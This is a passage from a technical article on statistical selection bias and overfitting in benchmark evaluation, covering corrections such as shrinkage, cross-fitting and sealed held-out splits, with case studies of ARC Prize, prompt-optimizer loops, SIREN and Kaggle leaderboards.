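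Dwork and colleagues propose adding random noise to each score before the developer sees it. The noise makes it harder to learn about individual items, but the score still shows roughly how good the candidate is. The number of items needed then grows as about the square root of the number of scores. They also give a method for which the number of items needed depends mainly on how many rounds the developer spends reacting to results. Testing sixteen prompts in one batch is therefore safer than testing them one after another and rewriting each in response to the last, as in Hu and Tang's loops.

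The Ladder, a leaderboard rule that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, restricts feedback in another way. It shows entrants a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This defeats the voting trick because the developer can't tell which random guessers scored slightly above or below 50%. But honest developers also learn little from attempts that don't improve on their best.

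### Why similar models overfit less than the worst case

The worst case requires a developer to combine scores very deliberately. Most developers change something, check whether the score went up and carry on, and most of their candidates are similar to one another, which limits the inflation. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test photographs. Pairs of models agreed on 85% of images on average. They would have agreed on 62% with the same accuracies but independent errors.

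Selection inflates scores less when the models are similar, because their scores rise and fall together. If one model's score is close to its true accuracy, a model that agrees with it on most items is unlikely to be far off. A cautious calculation that ignores similarity shows that one can test 257,397 models on ImageNet, at the average accuracy of 75.6%, with a 95% probability that every score is within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Mania and colleagues raised this number about fourfold by using the measured similarity between models. They reached about 100 million under a stronger assumption, that all models get a set of easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest. They acknowledge that this is not quite true of ImageNet models, but argue that the real pattern of mistakes probably allows even more models to be tested.

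Selection bias grows so slowly with the number of models that a fourfold increase in that number makes much less difference to the bias. By the agreement formula, 85% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6, which cuts selection bias by 37%. Mania and colleagues also looked at models from an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. These models averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of images. Two models that accurate would agree on 94% of images even if their errors were independent, so the correlation is again only about 0.6. High agreement alone can therefore give a false sense of safety, and a team should convert it into a correlation before relying on it.

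The size of ImageNet's test set limits selection bias more than the similarity between models does. Scores on it have a standard error of about 0.2 points, so picking the best of 66 equally good models would inflate the score by less than half a point, even if their errors were independent. On 400 items, the same choice would inflate it by about 5 points. Similarity between models also reduces the bias on a small test set, but it can't make up for having so few items.

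Similarity matters more when developers adapt, because it reduces the number of different candidates their reactions could lead to. If most of those candidates behave almost identically, the count in the bound falls, and so does the bound. Mania and colleagues offer this as one of several explanations for why earlier studies found so little overfitting on heavily used image benchmarks. They leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar.

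### Ten thousand scores on 100 tasks

ARC-AGI-1, the first of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmarks, provides a test of these calculations. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 ranked entries on the same 100 private tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on the last competition, states that the organisers had given participants "on the order of 10,000" scores on those tasks. It calls this a significant risk of overfitting, since every score could reveal a little about the hidden tasks.

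The winning entry in 2024, by a team called the ARChitects, scored 53.5%. The standard error on 100 tasks is about 5 points at that level, and *E_K* for 10,000 candidates is 3.85, so the simple formula gives a selection bias of 19 points. If that were right, the system's true accuracy would be about 34%. Using the 17,789 entries that Chollet and colleagues also report for 2024 alone adds less than a point to the bias, so the exact number of scores hardly matters. The worst-case bound for adaptive developers is too loose to be useful here, because √(10,000/100) is 10, or 1,000 percentage points.

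ARC Prize also has a separate "semi-private" set of 100 tasks, introduced in mid-2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ARChitects' system scored 56.0% on it, 2.5 points higher than on the private set. The winner of the 2020 competition scored 20% on the private set and 17% on the semi-private one. Neither difference looks like a bias of 19 points.

The formula fails mainly because the 10,000 entries were not equally good. The second- and third-placed teams in 2024 both scored 40%, 13.5 points behind the winner, so luck alone is very unlikely to have put the ARChitects first among the eligible teams. Most of the other scores came from entries with no real chance of winning. Selection among the ARChitects' own entries could still have inflated their score. If the team had chosen the best of 100 equally good versions whose errors correlated at 0.6, the formula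 would give a bias of about 8 points.

The comparison can't rule out inflation of 8 points. Each score comes from only 100 tasks, so the 95% interval for their difference extends about 14 points either way, from a private score that was 16 points too low to one that was 11 points too high. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, as Chollet and colleagues warn about ARC-AGI-1's test sets in general. The case therefore shows that the formula for equally good candidates can give far too high an estimate when one counts every score ever reported, but reusing the tasks may still have inflated the score.

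ARC-AGI-2 uses one hidden set for interim scores and another for final ones, each with 120 tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The separation matters more than the extra 20 tasks, which reduce the standard error by less than a tenth. Small sets also make it hard to tell whether such a design has worked. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that was tuned on 120 public tasks and scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks. The paper takes the 3-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting, but the 95% interval for the gap extends about 11 points either side of it.

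### Corrections that need no new data

Shrinkage is one of several ways to lower a winning score without collecting more items. All require results for every candidate, including the ones the team discarded. They correct only for selection among recorded candidates, so they can't fully undo the effect of edits someone made after reading the failed items.

Shrinkage has the lowest variance of these methods, because it multiplies the winner's distance from the average by a number below one. It assumes the candidates' true accuracies come from a common distribution, so if one candidate is a much stronger model than the rest, shrinkage will wrongly treat part of its lead as luck. The estimate of τ² is also unreliable with only a few candidates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its version, tested at Meta, reduces bias and gives reliable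 intervals even when its assumptions are badly wrong.

The bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the selection on artificial test sets. The team draws 400 items at random from its 400, allowing repeats, and recomputes every candidate's score on them. It picks the new winner and subtracts that candidate's score on the original items from its score on the drawn items. The average difference over a few hundred draws is the estimated bias, which the team subtracts from the original winning score. Drawing the same items for all candidates preserves the correlation between their scores.

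The bootstrap correction assumes that the candidates' observed scores can stand in for their true accuracies, which fails when the candidates are close. Noise spreads the scores out, so the candidates look more different than they are and the bootstrap underestimates the bias from selection. With equally good candidates, it finds only about 71% of the bias on average, or 2.9 of the 4.0 points in the earlier example. Drawing fewer items in each resample can fix this, but drawing too few makes the correction too large, and no established rule gives the right number. Subtracting the correction also usually adds variance, because the correction is itself an estimate.

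Nested cross-validation suits candidates that a team trains itself, such as models with different hyperparameters. The team splits its data into, say, five parts. It sets one part aside, runs the entire tuning process on the other four, and scores the winner on the part it set aside. It repeats this for each part and averages the five scores. This treats tuning as part of fitting the model, and Cawley and Talbot blamed optimistic results on the failure to do so. With sixteen settings and five-fold cross-validation inside each round, nested cross-validation takes 400 training runs, compared with 80 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation.

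The result estimates how well the tuning process works on four fifths of the data, not the quality of the system the team will deploy. The five rounds may each pick a different winner. They share most of their training data, so the spread of their scores is a poor measure of the uncertainty. The team must also be able to rerun the whole process automatically, which it can't do if a person chose the settings after looking at all the data.

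For finished candidates that need no training, the equivalent is cross-fitting. The team picks a winner on half the items and scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two scores. Neither score has selection bias, because each winner is scored on items that weren't used to choose it. But each choice uses only 200 of the 400 items, so the team is more likely to pick the wrong candidate. And if the two halves produce different winners, the average doesn't estimate the score of either one.

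*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) estimates the winner's true accuracy from its score and the runner-up's. Because the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's, it follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The paper's conditional estimate is the true accuracy at which the observed winning score would be the median of that distribution. The method assumes normal errors with known variances and correlations.

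Suppose the winner scored 76% on 400 items and errors are independent. If the runner-up scored 72%, the conditional estimate is 75.9%. If the runner-up scored 75%, the estimate falls to 73.0%. If the winner got one more item right than the runner-up, it drops to about 62%, and the confidence interval can become extremely wide. To prevent this, Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid estimate, which builds a wide interval that allows for every candidate that might have won and keeps the conditional estimate inside it. With sixteen candidates and standard settings, the hybrid estimate could not fall below about 68%.

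### When a correction improves the decision

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared these approaches, except nested cross-validation, in simulated experiments. The main simulations had two options and 20 to 100 observations in total, with 20,000 repetitions of each setting. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were close, while shrinkage often had the smallest average squared error. When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected score was best by both measures.

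They measure how close the options are in standard deviations of a single observation, which is hard to apply to benchmarks. In standard errors of a score, their "small" difference of 0.2 is a lead of about 0.6 to 1.4, and their "large" difference of 0.8 is a lead of about 2.5 to 5.7. On 400 items at 70% accuracy, a small difference would be a true lead of about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, and a large one about 6 to 13. Most close contests between prompts or checkpoints fall in the small range.

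The hybrid method's confidence intervals were often wider than necessary, but with yes-or-no outcomes and few observations they contained the true value less often than they should. Berman and colleagues recommend their own method, based on empirical likelihood, as the safer default for such outcomes.

If the team only wants to pick the best candidate, correcting the scores doesn't help. Berman and colleagues measure this with regret, the true performance of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Choosing the highest uncorrected score gave the lowest regret throughout, and methods that hold back half the data for scoring did worse. For example, if two candidates have true accuracies of 72% and 70% and independent errors, choosing on all 400 items picks the worse one 27% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.5 points. Choosing on 200 items picks it 33% of the time, for an expected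 regret of 0.7 points. A different candidate can still be best in use if some transfer worse than others.

A correction can help when the decision depends on how good the winner is, for instance whether to replace a system that already works. Suppose switching is worthwhile only if the new system's true accuracy is at least 74%. The winner's raw score of 76% is above that threshold. Its shrunk score is 72.5% if errors are independent, which is too low, but 74.6% if their correlation is 0.6, which is high enough. Berman and colleagues warn that removing bias usually makes the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that a team can no longer be confident that a real improvement is worth deploying.

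## Measuring selection bias with fresh items from the same source

Shrinkage and the other corrections estimate selection bias from scores the team already has. If the team can set some items aside, it can measure the bias directly by scoring the winner on items that weren't used to choose it. This also captures the inflation from hand edits, which those corrections miss.

### The sealed split

The team needs a pool of items from one source and a fixed comparator, a system it settled before seeing any score. It then takes five steps:

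1. Before any tuning, remove duplicates and group items that belong together, such as questions about the same document. Assign whole groups at random to the selection set or the sealed part.
2. Give the sealed part to someone outside the team, so that nobody can read it, train on it or score anything on it.
3. Tune and compare candidates on the selection set alone, in the configuration that the team will deploy.
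4. Freeze the winner by recording its model version, prompt, tools and settings.
5. Score the winner and the comparator on the sealed part, and the comparator on the selection set, with the same harness and scoring rule.

The team should keep the selection-set score that decided the winner, because a score from a rerun could include less of the luck that the team wants to measure.

Assigning items at random ensures that both parts are samples from the same distribution. If the team instead holds out the newest items or those from one customer, it introduces a distribution shift between the parts. Comparing identifiers alone can miss duplicates, because two items with different identifiers can have the same text. Hu and Tang found 12 questions that appeared both in their held-out set and in the pool from which they drew the other items. The overlap affected at most two of the 600 held-out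 items in any run, and removing all 12 did not change their conclusions.

Sealing items leaves fewer for choosing between candidates. A team that seals half of 800 items increases the standard error of each selection score by 41%, so selection bias rises and the team is more likely to pick the wrong candidate. The team can also use the sealed items only once, because if it sees the result, changes the system and scores it again, those items become a second selection set.

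### Reading the four scores

The winner's drop in score between the two parts estimates its adaptivity gap, and the comparator's drop shows whether the parts are equally hard. The table lists four patterns, with scores in percent.

| Winner, selection set | Winner, sealed part | Comparator, selection set | Comparator, sealed part | Winner's drop minus comparator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 6 |
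| 76 | 76 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 76 | 70 | 65 | 59 | 0 |
| 76 | 76 | 65 | 71 | 6 |

In the first row, only the winner's score falls. If the comparator runs on the same underlying model, selection is the likely cause, because contamination of that model would usually have lowered both scores. If the comparator runs on a different model, the winner's model may have been trained on the selection set. A second comparator that runs on the winner's model is therefore worth adding, since it takes little extra work.

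The second row shows no sign of selection bias, so a later drop in performance during use needs another explanation. In the fourth row, the sealed part is 6 points easier, which hides a 6-point gap.

The third row is the hardest to interpret. If the comparator falls too, either the parts differ or the selection items leaked into the training data of both systems. The parts can differ by chance. With 400 selection items and 2,100 sealed ones, the comparator's drop has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a 6-point fall is unlikely to be chance and the team should check how it assigned the items. A comparator whose training data predates the items can't have learned them, so if it falls as well, the parts probably differ. If it holds steady while newer models fall, a leak is more likely. Subtracting the comparator's drop is right when the parts differ, but wrong after a leak, because it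 removes the effect of the contamination the team wants to detect.

A leak of the whole pool is worse, because it raises every score in the table, so no system's score drops on the fresh items. The inflation shows up only in use, where it looks like distribution shift. Sealing off part of a benchmark that was already public therefore doesn't replace the contamination checks described earlier.

After a random split, the comparator's drop averages zero, so the winner's drop alone is an unbiased estimate of selection bias. Subtracting the comparator's drop removes the noise that both systems share but adds the comparator's own noise. This lowers the standard error only if the correlation between the two systems' errors is above 0.5. The standard error falls by 11% at a correlation of 0.6 and rises by 41% if the errors are independent.

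### How many fresh items the team needs

The winner's selection-set score is a known number, so uncertainty about its adaptivity gap comes only from the sealed part. Rearranging the earlier formula for the standard error of a score gives the number of sealed items, *m*, that the team needs for a standard error of *e* at a true accuracy of *A*:

$$m = \frac{A(1-A)}{e^2}.$$

At 70% accuracy, a standard error of 2 points requires (0.7 × 0.3)/0.02² = 525 items and gives a 95% interval of about ±4 points. A standard error of 1 point requires 2,100 items and gives an interval of about ±2 points.

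The number of sealed items needed depends on what the team wants to learn. To find out whether selection explains most of a 10-point drop, 525 items are plenty, since a measured gap of 1 point would rule out a selection bias above 5 points. Detecting a small bias takes more items. An 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level requires a standard error of about the gap divided by 2.8. In the earlier example of sixteen equal candidates on 400 items, selection bias was 4.0 points with independent errors and 2.6 with correlated ones. Detecting gaps of those sizes would take about 1,030 and 2,440 sealed items, several times the size of the selection set.

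These numbers assume that items are independent. If they come in groups of ten about the same document, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large. The team would then need about 1,000 items instead of 525.

One sealed split measures the gap for one winner on one selection set, and another selection set could give a quite different gap. More sealed items would measure this winner's gap more precisely, but they wouldn't show the average gap that the tuning process produces. Estimating that average requires repeating the whole process on new selection sets.

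### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Hu and Tang measured selection bias this way in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. Each run starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model sees its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The program scores these on the same selection set every round and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. A held-out set of 600 items gives a close estimate of true accuracy.

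They pre-registered their main study, fixing its design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool of 256 items, so changing the size of the selection set changed only how well the loop could measure its candidates. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. The two models, from the Qwen2.5 family, had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

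The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points. Inflation is the final instruction's selection-set score minus its held-out accuracy. The true gain is the final instruction's held-out accuracy minus the starting instruction's.

| Setting | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 64 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
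| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Each 16-item average of inflation has a standard error of 2.5 to 4.5 points, so the differences between tasks may be noise. The fall in inflation from 16 to 256 items was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just short of significant in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

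The clearest false gain was on Banking77, where the score on a 16-item selection set rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, the instructions did improve, and a larger selection set helped the loop find better ones. Hu and Tang had predicted the same benefit on GSM8K but didn't find it.

Most of the inflation appeared early. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction's own luck averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 over the last ten. Later rounds brought little improvement because most rewrites made the instruction worse. In separate runs that scored every candidate on the held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction.

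### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers. GEPA has a language model analyze failures and write new instructions, adds promising versions to a pool, and returns the one with the best score on a validation set. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed list of instructions, then searches among them using validation scores. Both use the validation set as the selection set. The next table compares the gain on that set with the gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs.

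| Optimizer and task | Validation gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Validation gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA rows compare runs after 1,000 evaluations, each of which scores one program on one item. The table concerns the validation scores that a user sees while the optimizer runs. It doesn't cast doubt on the gains published by GEPA's developers, who report accuracy on separate test sets.

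More search increased selection bias when the validation set was small. After 2,250 evaluations with 16 items, GEPA's measured gain exceeded its true gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. By then it had 91 programs in its pool, compared with 9 when it used 256 items. Yet its true gains were no better with 256 items, because scoring each candidate took sixteen times as many evaluations, so GEPA could try far fewer. MIPROv2 had nearly the same list of instructions at both sizes, and its true gain on TREC roughly doubled with the larger set.

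The starting program acts as a fixed comparator in these figures. This comparison matters because the items in a small validation set can happen to be unusually hard for both programs, which can hide selection bias completely. For example, with 16 validation items from TREC, MIPROv2 overstated its gain over the starting program by 5.5 points, although the returned program scored only 0.2 points above its held-out accuracy on average. The starting program's score on those sets ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high.

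### The 64-item audit

Developers of such loops usually can't spare 600 extra items, so Hu and Tang tested smaller sealed sets. They scored each run's starting instruction and the instruction it had reached after 19 rounds on 64 items that the loop had never used. That takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates.

In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gain on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average. Its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter, was 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias and cut this error to 5.7 points. An audit with 16 items reduced it only to 10.7 points, about the same as shrinkage, which needs no extra evaluations. With 128 items, the error was 4.4 points.

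An error of 5.7 points is still large when the true gain in those runs averaged 6.2. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The audit also helps less as the selection set grows. With 256 selection items, the loop's own figure was typically off by 4.7 points, and the 64-item audit by 6.7. A small audit can remove a 2-point bias but add a larger random error, so a sealed part much smaller than the selection set is useful mainly when the team suspects a large bias.

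### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

A developer might try to prevent selection bias, rather than measure it afterwards, by accepting fewer changes. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the simple rule of keeping any measured improvement. The first accepts a new instruction only if it is significantly better in a statistical test. The second, select-then-confirm, picks the best version on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The third uses results from a pilot study to estimate how much of each measured gain is real.

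None of these methods improved the results of whole runs. With 16 items, held-out accuracy was 2.1 points lower with the pilot-based rule than with the simple rule (95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above), and 1.6 points lower with select-then-confirm. The significance test rejected nearly everything and missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC.

The rules had looked better on single decisions. When Hu and Tang drew fresh items for each decision, the pilot-based rule gained 0.77 points per decision over the simple rule, mainly by accepting fewer changes. But a whole run reuses its items. After the first acceptance, the current instruction has been chosen partly because it happened to score well on those items, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang suggest that this already makes the simple rule less likely to accept changes, though they did not isolate the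 effect. Reuse also weakens select-then-confirm, because the half that confirms one choice has helped shape the candidates for the next. A stricter rule therefore doesn't remove the need for items that the run never uses.

### Tuning hyperparameters on the test set

A much larger experiment found far smaller effects. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much a researcher gains by breaking the usual rule against choosing hyperparameters on the test data. They used two image-style benchmarks, MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and three language tasks, RTE, MRPC and CoLA, with eight model designs on each.

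For each run, the researchers made a new random split into training, validation and test data, then trained 30 models of one design with randomly drawn hyperparameters. From the same 30 models, they picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and took the difference between the two models' test scores as the gap. They repeated this 30 times for each design.

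| Benchmark | Test items per run | Average gap, range over eight designs | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 points | 26% |
| MRPC | about 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 13% |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 points | 20% |

In most of the runs with no gap, one model was best on both sets, so choosing on the test set gained nothing.

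On average, this gap equals the inflation (the test-chosen model's test score minus its own true accuracy) if the two chosen models are equally good on average. The validation-chosen model's test score averages its true accuracy because the test set played no part in choosing it. The two models are equally good on average when the validation and test sets have the same size and source, because swapping the sets would then change nothing. Fregonara and colleagues met this condition by splitting the leftover data in half. If the validation set were larger than the test set, the validation-chosen model would be better on average, and the gap would understate the inflation. A smaller validation set would make the gap overstate it.

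A check on 2,000 newly collected CIFAR-10-style images supports the assumption. Models chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% accuracy on these images and models chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, so the advantage of choosing on the test set did not carry over to new images.

The average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 20 of the 24 combinations of design and benchmark that they show for MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, and in 15 of the 16 for RTE and CoLA. They conclude that the inflation is small compared with ordinary experimental noise. But the noise averages out over repeated runs, while the inflation always favours the researcher who tuned on the test set. On MRPC, choosing on the test set was enough to lift five of the seven lower-ranked designs past the validation-chosen score of the design directly above. If everyone tunes on the test set, the scores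 rise by similar amounts and the rankings barely change, with only one pair of adjacent designs swapping places on MRPC.

They also report that the inflation is statistically significant for all 40 combinations, but that result was nearly guaranteed. The model chosen by test score has the highest test score by definition, so the gap can never be negative, and any run with a gap above zero counts towards significance.

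### Why one experiment found 17 points and the other found 1

Most of the difference between the two studies comes from the size of the selection set. The average gap on MRPC was 1.3 points with about 750 test items. Since selection bias for closely matched candidates falls with the square root of the number of items, the same search on 16 items would give a gap of about 8.8 points.

Hu and Tang's items were also noisier. The score on a right-or-wrong item varies most when accuracy is near 50%. Where their results allow an estimate, accuracy at the end of the 16-item runs was between about 24% and 64%, compared with an average of 84% on MRPC, which makes each item 16% to 36% noisier. Their loops also scored up to 80 candidates instead of 30, which adds about 19% to the estimate by the expected-maximum formula. Together, these adjustments raise the estimate to between 12 and 14 points, near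 the lower end of the 13 to 20 points Hu and Tang found. For 256 items, the same calculation gives 3 to 3.5 points, within the observed range of 1 to 5.

The remaining difference with 16 items probably has two causes. On so few items, chance affects scores a lot relative to the true differences between candidates, so those differences limit the bias less than they do on 750 items. The loops also ran for 20 rounds, each building on the last winner, while Fregonara and colleagues drew all their settings at random without looking at earlier scores. They acknowledge that a search that learns from its results could overfit more. The scaling is rough because the tasks and models differ, but the two studies don't really contradict each other. Choosing once among 30 settings on several thousand items inflates the score by a fraction of a point, while 20 rounds of edits on 16 items can inflate it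 by more than the true improvement.

### SIREN's repeated splits

A single sealed part uses each item for only one purpose. SIREN, a method from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, uses the same items for choosing and scoring, but never for both within one split. It extends the cross-fitting described earlier and works as follows:

1. Finish tuning and freeze a shortlist of candidates, such as the prompts that the optimizer kept.
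2. Take a separate pool of items that the tuning never touched, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score every candidate on the held-out half and take the average with those weights.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

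If candidate *k* scores *s_k* on the scoring half, as a fraction between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top scorer. SIREN then uses a form of bootstrap to compute a confidence interval. It calculates how much each item moves the final estimate, both through the held-out scores and through the weights the item helped to set. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers and adds them up, repeating this 2,000 times to measure how much the estimate would vary with a different pool. This takes little compute because it doesn't require rerunning the tuning.

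The intervals are valid for large pools when the items are independent of one another and of the shortlist, the shortlist is small compared with the pool, and the weights change smoothly with the scores. Always picking the single top scorer breaks the last condition, because one item can switch the winner when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, intervals for that rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the smooth weights. The intervals also leave out variation from rerunning the tuning.

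SIREN estimates the average performance of a candidate drawn at random from the shortlist with these weights, which can be far from the best candidate's performance. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, and since scores lie between 0 and 1, the weights are then almost equal. Suppose a shortlist has one candidate with a true accuracy of 76% and fifteen with 70%, and the scores match the true values. The best candidate gets a weight of 6.6% and each of the others gets 6.2%, so SIREN would report about 70.4%. With τ at 0.01, the best candidate would get 96% of the weight and the estimate would be 75.8%, but weighting this sharply is closer to picking the top scorer and needs a larger pool.

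Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, using two tuning methods. Across the four combinations of subject and tuning method, the best candidate's score on the whole pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. But the reference was the average result of SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 random splits, so SIREN was bound to come close. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between the other estimates and the reference can partly reflect a difference in what they measure.

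One of those methods, cross-fitting repeated over random splits, gives a fairer estimate of the selection bias. Its results were 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. The best candidate's score on the whole pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than these results in all four combinations. Most of that gap is probably selection bias, though a small part may reflect better choices on the full pool. For the mathematics questions with random search, reusing the items could therefore account for only about 0.8 points of the apparent 3.1-point bias.

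A team that will deploy one frozen winner should therefore use a sealed part, because it measures that system. SIREN suits a team that wants to compare tuning methods or budgets, has a clean evaluation pool, and is willing to report the average of a shortlist.

### Public and private leaderboards

Machine-learning competitions have used sealed splits for years. On Kaggle, the best-known competition platform, entrants usually see their scores on a public part of the test data during the contest, and the organisers rank them at the end on a private part. If the organisers split the data at random, the difference between an entry's two scores estimates how much its team overfitted the public part.

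The main historical study of these differences is a 2019 meta-analysis by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues. Fregonara and colleagues summarise it as finding that overfitting was small and did not change the rankings of models. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a more recent survey of fifteen years of competitions, also concludes that entries generalise well on average. It was written for a Kaggle hackathon and has not been peer reviewed. An average over competitions can also hide serious overfitting in those with small test sets.

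A 2026 muscle-ultrasound competition had a small test set of 103 public and 206 private images. Entrants measured the angle, length and thickness of muscle structures, and lower scores meant smaller errors. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, analysed the changes made to one entry, which finished 69th of 690. Its largest documented correction, for images with non-square pixels, improved the public score by 0.029 and the private score by 0.037. But of 20 small corrections made late in the contest, only 9 changed both scores in the same direction, about as many as expected by chance. Kooklan puts their scatter at 0.005 to 0.008, which was larger than most of their effects on the public score.

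This is a single entry analysed by its own developer, but it shows that an entry can do well on the private part because of a few real improvements, even though half of its later changes were noise. A comparison of final scores would miss this, but looking at each change separately shows when tuning stopped helping.

The private part may not have been fully independent either. Kooklan infers that 140 of the 309 images came from 28 recordings, with five images from each, and the organisers did not publish which images went into which part. If images from the same recording went into both parts, entrants were tuning on near-copies of the private images, and the private scores would understate the overfitting.

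Private scores can also have selection bias. The top private score is too high on average, like any winning score. Kaggle also ranked each team in that competition by the better private score of two entries the team selected, which adds a little more selection. To measure overfitting, one can take the entry with each team's best public score and check its private score.

### Private parts that are not random samples

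If the organisers don't split the data at random, the public score minus the private score includes a distribution gap as well as the adaptivity gap, and the sealed part can no longer be used to separate the two causes. Organisers may have good reasons for such a split, such as testing whether entries work on later data or in another hospital, but a lower score on the sealed part is then not by itself evidence of overfitting.

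*MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes an example, the search benchmark of the same name. Its leaderboard for ranking documents tested every entry on 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The private queries came from an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which chooses queries that are neither too easy nor too hard. The labels also differed, since each public query has roughly one document marked as relevant, while NIST's assessors graded many documents per query on a four-point scale.

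An entry could therefore score differently on the private queries because of their difficulty, the labels, overfitting or chance. The benchmark's makers could isolate the effect of the labels by scoring an entry on the same 45 private queries with both sets of labels, since those queries also had labels of the public kind. Comparing public and private queries under the public kind of label still wouldn't separate overfitting from difficulty. Because there are so few private queries, the standard error of the private score is about eleven times that of the public score, so only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

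Craswell and colleagues also resampled the public queries 1,000 times, and the leading entry on the document leaderboard stayed first in 91% of the trials. As they note, a leaderboard can be stable and still be overfitted. Resampling reuses the queries that guided the entrants, so it can show that a lead isn't due to a few lucky queries, but not how the entry would do on new ones.

A baseline that nobody tuned on the leaderboard can recover some of the lost information. Suppose the baseline falls by 5 points on the private part, while an entry that a group refined over many submissions falls by 8. The baseline's drop suggests that the private part is harder, and the other entry's additional 3-point drop may be due to overfitting. This assumes that the harder queries lower both systems' scores equally, an assumption that a random split would not have required.

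## Using rebuilt test sets and many models when no fresh same-source items exist

A sealed split works only if someone set items aside before tuning began, and for most public benchmarks nobody did. A rebuilt test set can replace the missing items, but one system's drop in score on it combines the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap.

Recht and colleagues therefore looked at many models at once. On a long-used benchmark, later models have usually had more tuning on the same test items, because each builds on earlier models that scored well. If that tuning inflates scores, it should inflate later models' scores more. Later models also score higher, so a graph of new accuracy against original accuracy should flatten towards the top, where each extra point on the original set would bring less than a point on the new one (a slope below one). A slope of one or more suggests that the later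 models' gains are real.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

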